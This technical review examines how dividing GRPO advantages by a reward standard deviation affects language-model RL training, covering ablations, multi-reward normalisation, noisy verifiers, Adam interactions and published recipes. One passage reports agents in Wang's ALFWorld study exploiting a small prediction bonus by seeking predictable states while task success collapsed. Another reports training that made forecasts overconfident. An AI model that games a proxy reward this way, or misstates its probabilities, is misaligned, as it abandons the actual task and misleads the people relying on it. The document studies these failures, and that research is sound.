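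In an ablation in *RAGEN-2*, agents learned less from prompts with low reward variance on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The paper compares four runs, each trained at every step on a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance. The runs trained on the highest and second-highest quarters reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, while the other two reached 10.7% and 11.0%. Agents would learn less from low-variance prompts even without dividing by the standard deviation, so this result does not isolate the effect of the division.

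A comparison of algorithms comes closer to testing that. If scaling amplifies noise in low-variance groups, discarding those groups should help GRPO more than Dr. GRPO. On Sokoban, keeping only the prompts with the most reward variance raised GRPO's best success rate by 9.0 percentage points and lowered Dr. GRPO's by 0.4. On FrozenLake, a navigation task, the same filter lowered GRPO's by 3.0 points and raised Dr. GRPO's by 0.6. On the two mathematics tasks, the effects were small and positive for both. PPO gained the most of these algorithms on Sokoban, 16.0 points, although it doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so low-variance prompts must also do harm in other ways.

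High variance does not always indicate a useful signal either. When Wang, Gui and colleagues made more of the agent's moves in FrozenLake random, the filter helped up to a randomness of 50%, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%, where most of the variance in rewards came from luck.

### Small bonuses at full strength

Developers often add a bonus or penalty to the main reward, for instance for correct formatting or a short answer. They give it a small coefficient so that it counts for much less than success on the task, but dividing by the standard deviation can cancel that coefficient.

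Suppose success earns 10, failure earns 0, and a secondary bonus is worth at most 0.1. In a group of four with two successes, the standard deviation is about 5, so the full bonus changes an advantage by about 0.02. If all four attempts fail and two earn the full bonus, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.05 and the advantages are ±1, so the advantages with and without the bonus differ by 2, a hundred times as much.

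Reducing the bonus to 0.01 would not help in the failed group, because the standard deviation would fall to 0.005 and the advantages would still be ±1. In general, if $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $s_i$ the unweighted bonus of attempt $i$, then in a group with no other variation

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar s}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The coefficient matters again only when $\lambda\sigma_s$ is as small as the constant that implementations add to the divisor, or when something else in the group varies by a similar amount. On prompts where all the policy's answers are right, a length penalty is the only thing that still varies, so it determines the whole update.

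Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how harmful dividing by the standard deviation can be. Wang trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure, plus a small bonus for predicting the next observation. The bonus at each step was $\lambda$ times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. These bonuses add up to at most $\lambda$ over an attempt, so they seemed too small to distort the goal.

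With scaling, the runs ended with prediction accuracy near 100% and task success near zero, because the agent had found situations it could predict without making progress on the task. The title refers to the puzzle in the philosophy of mind of why a creature that minimises surprise does not simply stay in a dark room.

Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between about 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend, and final success was 0% or 1%. Advantages this large are impossible in a group of four whole attempts, but the code pooled every step of the four attempts, up to 200 values, before computing the mean and standard deviation. Gradually lowering the coefficient during training did not prevent the collapse either. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of a run without the bonus.

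That last comparison changes only the scaling, so it is good evidence that scaling was necessary for the collapse. Scaling was not sufficient, because the runs without the bonus also used it and did not collapse. Those runs even included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which scaling also enlarged in failed groups. A small term seems to do lasting damage only if it keeps varying between attempts and the policy can raise it without making progress on the task. With scaling off, the bonus was harmless but did not improve on the matching run without it. The study is a preprint by a single author.

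### Several rewards added together

A similar loss occurs when the code adds several equally important rewards before normalising. Suppose a response earns 1 for a right answer and 1 for the required format. In one group of two, the better response gets only the format right, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the better response gets both right, so the totals are 0 and 2. Normalising gives advantages of ±1 in both groups, so the response that satisfied both requirements gets the same advantage as the one that satisfied only the format.

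GDPO, a variant of GRPO for training with several rewards, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the normalised rewards. This gives the better response an advantage of 1 in the first group, where only the format varied, and 2 in the second.

Normalising each reward separately also changes their relative weights. Suppose one of four responses has a right answer in the wrong format, two have wrong answers in the right format, and one has a wrong answer in the wrong format. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so normalising the sum gives the first three responses the same advantage, 0.58. Separate normalisation gives 0.73 to the response with the right answer and 0.42 to each of the two with the right format. The right answer counts for more because it was rarer in this group, which made the standard deviation of that reward smaller. In another group, the right format could be rarer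 and count for more.

Separate normalisation does not preserve a reward's coefficient either. If the format reward is worth 0.1 instead of 1, dividing it by its own standard deviation removes the 0.1 in every group, not just in groups where nothing else varies, so the code must apply such weights after normalising. Dividing each reward by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch keeps its weight the same across groups.

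### Overconfident forecasts

Scaling can also teach a model to misstate probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast whether an event would happen. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability, so a policy that maximises it should be well calibrated, meaning that events it gives an 80% chance should happen 80% of the time.

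All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on that outcome. The next table gives the advantage of the higher forecast in groups of two when the true probability is 80%.

| Forecasts | Rule | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 85% | Centring only | +0.06 | −0.26 | −0.001 |
| 75% and 85% | Scaling | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |
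| 85% and 95% | Centring only | +0.06 | −0.55 | −0.07 |
| 85% and 95% | Scaling | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

With centring only, the higher forecast usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot. These gains and losses nearly balance for forecasts on either side of 80%, and the losses outweigh the gains at higher forecasts. Scaling makes the gains and losses equal in size, so the higher forecast is favoured because the event usually happens.

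The result does not depend on having only two forecasts. For forecasts close to some value $q$, the reward rises with the forecast at a rate of $1/q$ if the event happens and falls at a rate of $1/(1-q)$ if it does not. With true probability $p$, the average slope is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero at $q = p$. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factors $1/q$ and $1/(1-q)$, and the average push becomes proportional to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. This no longer depends on $q$. For any event more likely than not, the push is upwards however high the forecast already is.

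The experiments match this prediction. In a synthetic test with 20 categories of question, GRPO's forecasts went to 99%, the highest available value, for every category with a true probability above one half, and to 1%, the lowest, for every category below it. Bereket and Leskovec also trained Qwen3-4B on laboratory data to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. They measured calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies after sorting the forecasts into ten bins.

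| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without scaling | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

The first two rows differ only in the division by the group's standard deviation, so comparing them gives direct evidence of its effect. In the synthetic test, the number of updates per batch and the clipping limits made almost no difference. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecast was on the correct side of 50%, was nearly the same for every algorithm, so a benchmark that counts only right and wrong answers would not have revealed the problem.

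## Does scaling help or hurt in practice?

Discarding the size of reward differences helps by making training independent of the reward's units. A developer can replace one reward model with another without choosing a new learning rate. With centring alone, rewards ten times as large would give a gradient ten times as large.

### Checkers that distort rewards

Scaling also corrects for a checker that compresses all its rewards evenly. Suppose a cautious checker gives 0.2 to a response that deserves 0, 0.8 to one that deserves 1, and proportional scores in between. It turns each reward $r$ into $\alpha r + \beta$, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Centring removes $\beta$ and scaling removes $\alpha$, as they do for any positive $\alpha$ and any $\beta$.

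This works only if the checker distorts every reward in the group in the same way. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, study a programming task where it may not. A response earns the share of unit tests (small automatic checks) that its program passes, but a response with no code block gets a fixed penalty of −0.25, which errors in the test results leave unchanged. Let $z_i$ be the centred reward of response $i$ before the distortion. Let $h_i$ be 1 for a tested response and 0 for a penalised one, minus the group's average of these values. The centred reward after the distortion is

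$$\alpha z_i + \big[\beta - 0.25\,(\alpha - 1)\big]\,h_i.$$

The second term acts as a bonus or penalty for having a code block, and scaling cannot remove it. The table shows its effect when the cautious judge evaluates a group of four responses. Two contain programs that pass every test, one contains a program that fails every test, and one has no code block.

| Response | True reward | Advantage | Distorted reward | Advantage |
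|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes (each of two) | 1 | +0.99 | 0.8 | +0.93 |
| Fails | 0 | −0.77 | 0.2 | −0.42 |
| No code block | −0.25 | −1.21 | −0.25 | −1.44 |

The update now penalises the missing code block more and the failing program less. If every response in the group had a code block, the distortion would have no effect.

Random errors are harder to correct. Suppose a checker that gives 1 or 0 reverses each result independently with a probability of 10%. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. This compresses the gap in average rewards, as the cautious judge does, but the errors also add variance, so the divisor does not shrink in proportion. For a prompt with a true success rate of 10% and a large group, the standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers therefore falls by 38% with scaling, compared with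 20% with centring alone.

Plesner and colleagues show that the pattern of errors matters as well as their rate. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems, with 16 responses per problem, and reversed 10% of the test results in three different patterns, all of which give a given program the same expected reward. The best validation reward averaged 0.900 without errors and 0.891 when all the results in a group flipped together. It fell to 0.864 when the results flipped separately for each response, and to 0.854 when they flipped separately for each test, though these last two averages come from only two seeds each.

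Flipping the rewards for a whole group reverses every advantage in it, provided no response has a format penalty. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one, with or without scaling. The model's tolerance of these flips is therefore not evidence that scaling helps, even though all the runs used it.

### What Adam and gradient clipping hide

Adam already provides much of this independence from units. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and of the squared gradient, $v$. It then moves the parameter by

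$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both grow tenfold and the step stays the same. The cancellation fails if the gradients are small enough for $\epsilon$ to matter, or if the loss contains a term that scaling leaves alone, such as GRPO's distance penalty.

Adam takes time to adjust when the factor changes during training. With common settings, $m$ keeps 90% of its previous value at each update and $v$ keeps 99.9%, so $v$ reflects roughly the last thousand updates. If a steady gradient suddenly doubles, Adam's steps are 82% longer than before after 20 updates and still 18% longer after 1,000. If $v$ keeps only 98%, as in the runs by Plesner and colleagues, the steps are just 17% longer after about 50 updates.

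With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation of the raw rewards over the batch falls from 0.5 at 50% accuracy to about 0.2 at 96%. Dividing by it therefore multiplies the gradient by a factor about two and a half times larger at the end of training than at the start. Adam cancels only part of this change, so batch scaling can act like a learning rate that rises as the policy improves.

Gradient clipping, which is separate from PPO's clipping, can also hide the scale of the rewards. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a limit, often 1, the code shrinks the gradient to that length. With a limit of 1, a tenfold increase in the rewards that lengthens a gradient from 3 to 30 has no effect, because both lengths are clipped to 1. But the increase does matter if two batches have gradients of length 0.3 and 3. Before the increase, these are clipped to 0.3 and 1. After it, they grow to 3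 and 30, and both are clipped to 1. A larger scale can therefore make batches with weak gradients count as much as batches with strong ones.

Neither mechanism restores the relative weights of prompts within a batch, because both act only on the gradient summed over the prompts. Under Adam, comparing group scaling with centring alone therefore mainly tests the effect of reweighting prompts, along with any change in the overall scale over time.

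### Reward variance as a guide to step size

Another argument for scaling concerns how long a step can safely be. Gradient ascent follows the gradient at the current parameters, but the gradient changes along the way. The rate of this change is called the curvature, and the higher it can be, the shorter the step must be. A standard step size is one divided by the largest possible curvature. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that the variance of a prompt's rewards limits its curvature, so dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the step on prompts where a longer one is safe.

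In the simplest case, a policy chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and its success rate $p$ depends on one logit. The slope of the success rate is $p(1-p)$ and its curvature is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. Both are at most $p(1-p)$ in size, which is the variance of a reward of 1 or 0. So when the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, its success rate changes slowly with the logit and the slope stays nearly constant.

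For a policy whose logits are linear functions of fixed features, Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature for a prompt is at most $4X^2\,p(1-p)$, where $X$ measures the size of the features. This bound applies at a single point, but the curvature has to be bounded along the whole step. Within a distance of $\sigma/X$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the curvature is at most $2.5\,X^2\sigma$. The bound for a whole step is therefore proportional to the standard deviation, which is the quantity GRPO divides by.

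They then compare upper bounds on how quickly the gradient approaches zero with and without scaling. Scaling multiplies the bound by

$$C = 2.5 \times (\text{average } \sigma \text{ over prompts and updates}),$$

so it gives the better guarantee if the average standard deviation is below 0.4. If all prompts had the same success rate, this would mean a rate below 20% or above 80%. If the policy solved every prompt half of the time, $C$ would be 1.25 and centring alone would have the better bound. The step sizes in the proofs explain the threshold. The step along a prompt's gradient is $1/X^2$ without scaling and $0.4/(\sigma X^2)$ with it, so scaling takes the longer step exactly when $\sigma$ is below 0.4.

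The proof assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response and that each update uses the exact gradient for one randomly chosen prompt. It also assumes that the algorithm has access to the true reward variance and uses plain gradient ascent instead of Adam. Finally, it assumes that the features of different prompts are orthogonal, so an update for one prompt doesn't affect any other.

The last assumption rules out conflicts between prompts, as Bay and Yearick's simulation did. Ge and colleagues found that gradients from different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became increasingly coupled. They therefore proved a second result without this assumption, for a variant called IS-GRPO. It selects each prompt with a probability proportional to $\sigma$ and then divides that prompt's gradient by $\sigma$. The two factors cancel on average:

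$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\cdot\frac{\nabla p_i}{\sigma_i} = \frac{\sum_i \nabla p_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The expected update therefore points along the gradient of average accuracy, without the extra weight that ordinary scaling gives to very easy and very hard prompts. The second result supports dividing by $\sigma$ to choose the step size, but not GRPO's reweighting of prompts.

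Ge and colleagues also looked for the link between variance and curvature in a real model. The correlation between reward variance and estimated curvature was 0.41 when they measured both at the same checkpoint, and close to zero when they used different checkpoints. They estimated curvature from the Fisher information of the model's log-probabilities, which is related to the curvature of the success rate but not identical to it.

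### A gain at 1.5 billion parameters and none at 7 billion

Ge and colleagues then compared three rules that subtract the group mean. The first then divides by the group's standard deviation, the second divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the mini-batch, and the third does not divide. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, split into easy and hard questions, with eight responses per question and three seeds. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds.

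| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

The three rules performed alike for the first 100 iterations. Many groups gave no learning signal, and the remaining prompts had similar success rates, so their group divisors were similar. Between iterations 100 and 300, success rates spread out and group scaling's lead over no scaling grew to about 3 points on the easy questions and 7 on the hard ones. The lead then narrowed. All three rules used the learning rate that worked best without scaling, which should have favoured no scaling. The ranking was similar when each rule used its own best rate.

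The size of the gain is somewhat surprising. With eight responses and rewards of 1 and 0, $1/\sigma$ lies between 2 and 3 for every group with mixed rewards. Group scaling can therefore change the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of about 1.5, and Adam cancels most of the scaling that the prompts share. Batch scaling uses the same divisor for every prompt in the mini-batch, so its lead of 1.0 to 1.6 points over no scaling cannot come from reweighting. The rising scale described above is a possible cause, because the run was short compared with the memory of Adam's squared-gradient average.

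At 7 billion parameters, the three rules gave indistinguishable accuracy. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 256 MATH problems of all difficulty levels and measured accuracy on the same problems, again with three seeds. Late in training, accuracy was 85.9% with group scaling, 85.4% with batch scaling and 86.1% without scaling, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds. IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, probably because it stopped using its batches on problems the policy had already solved.

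Large models may still benefit from scaling despite this result. The 7B model solved 68% of the problems before training, so few prompts still produced a gradient, and those few had similar success rates. The training data and batch size also differed from the smaller experiment. When Ge and colleagues trained the same 7B model on only the harder MATH problems and tested it on AMC problems outside the training set, group scaling finished about 6 points ahead of no scaling and 2 points ahead of batch scaling, though that run had a single seed and a small test set.

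The condition $C < 1$ held in both the 1.5B runs and the 7B run with IS-GRPO, where $C$ ended at 0.47. It held even early in the 1.5B runs, when scaling made no visible difference, so a better bound is not enough to predict a gain. The prompts that still produce a gradient must also differ in success rate.

### Removing scaling with graded rewards

Experiments with reward models give the opposite result. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses per prompt and rewards from a model trained on human preferences. In some runs, they multiplied this reward by a measure of how much each response differed from the others in its group. One measure counted four-word sequences that no other response contained. The other, which they call Darling,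 used a classifier to judge whether two responses said the same thing.

For each of the three rewards, they trained with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use another language model to judge responses, and the table gives win rates in per cent. The last column is the average number of distinct meanings among the model's several responses to the same prompt.

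| Reward | Scaling | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual wording | Yes | 48.5 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
| Quality × unusual wording | No | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × different meaning | No | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

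Removing scaling improved every result except one Arena-Hard score, which fell by 0.9 points. That fall could be chance, because the Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about 3 to 4 points. The largest change was in the variety of meanings. The untrained model gave 5.28 distinct responses on average, and training with the meaning-based reward preserved this variety only when scaling was removed.

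Li and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the rewards, which scaling amplifies when responses are nearly tied. This could also explain the loss of variety, because the update then pushes the policy strongly towards one of several equally good responses. The comparison does not prove this mechanism, because their loss also penalises distance from the reference model, and removing the division changes the relative weight of that penalty.

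They report that scaling neither helped nor hurt on competition mathematics with an exact checker. They conclude that scaling helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when rewards are noisy and close together. Their experiments support the claim about harm but show no case where scaling helped.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, chose not to scale for a similar reason. Their reward combines three parts, each between 0 and 1. A language model checks the response against a list of criteria written for the prompt, with 1 for a criterion that the response meets, 0.5 for one that it partly meets and 0 otherwise. The model also marks the response as a whole, and programs check explicit requirements such as length. The advantage is

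$$A_i = 6\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group. The fixed multiplier keeps advantages about as large as they would be with scaling, while avoiding unstable values when the rewards in a group are nearly equal.

Suppose a prompt has ten equally weighted criteria and no requirement that a program can check. At the start of training, the list of criteria and the overall mark each count for half of the reward. If 16 responses get identical scores, except that the judge gives one of them 1 instead of 0.5 on a single criterion, that response's reward is 0.025 higher. Its advantage would be 3.87 with scaling but is 0.14 with the fixed multiplier. A judge could easily make an error of this size, and scaling would turn it into the largest advantage possible in a group of 16.

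The multiplier probably matters little, because Weng and colleagues use Adam. Training with this recipe raised the average over five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points on four models. Those runs all left out the division, so they do not show whether leaving it out helped, although the paper reports that a separate ablation supported the choice.

### What published recipes use

Published recipes differ on whether to divide advantages by a standard deviation, and on which one to use. The original GRPO and the Swift library's default use the group's, REINFORCE++ uses the batch's, and *Falcon Perception-HD* does not divide. Plesner et al. kept division by the group's standard deviation in their programming experiments, while Li et al. and Weng et al. removed it for open-ended tasks.

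Implementations also differ in how they compute the standard deviation. Some divide the sum of squared deviations by $G$ and others by $G-1$, as in the normalisation code that Plesner and colleagues recovered. For groups of 16, dividing by $G-1$ makes every advantage about 3% smaller. This factor is the same for every group of a given size, so Adam cancels nearly all of it.

### Which conditions predict the result?

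The type of reward matters most, because it determines how much difference scaling can make. With rewards of 1 and 0, the limit is a factor of 1.5 for groups of eight responses and about 4 for groups of 64, but Ge and colleagues tested only groups of eight. Graded rewards have no such limit. In the example with ten criteria, the divisor is 0.006, about 40 times smaller than it would be if the one response had earned 1 and the others 0.

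Scaling gives extra weight to groups with similar rewards, and whether this does harm depends on noise. Removing scaling helped with the reward model that Li and colleagues used. It also helped in Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting experiments, where the difficulty was chance outcomes, and in Wang's household tasks, where it was a small bonus. Scaling could work better with a precise graded reward whose differences are small but real, but none of these experiments tested one.

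With an exact checker, the spread of success rates across prompts is the best available predictor of whether scaling will help. Scaling has little to reweight when most groups give no learning signal or when the remaining prompts are equally difficult. This fits the early phase of the 1.5B runs and the 7B run on mostly solved problems. The same model could therefore benefit from scaling on one dataset and not on another, as the two 7B runs suggest.

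The results on mathematics still conflict. Ge and colleagues measured gains of 2 to 4 points at 1.5 billion parameters, while Li and colleagues and *Magistral* report no clear effect. The difference could be due to model size, the spread of difficulty, the optimiser's settings or the training method. Ge and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Telling these explanations apart would require training models of several sizes on prompts with the same spread of initial success rates, and tuning the learning rate separately for each rule.
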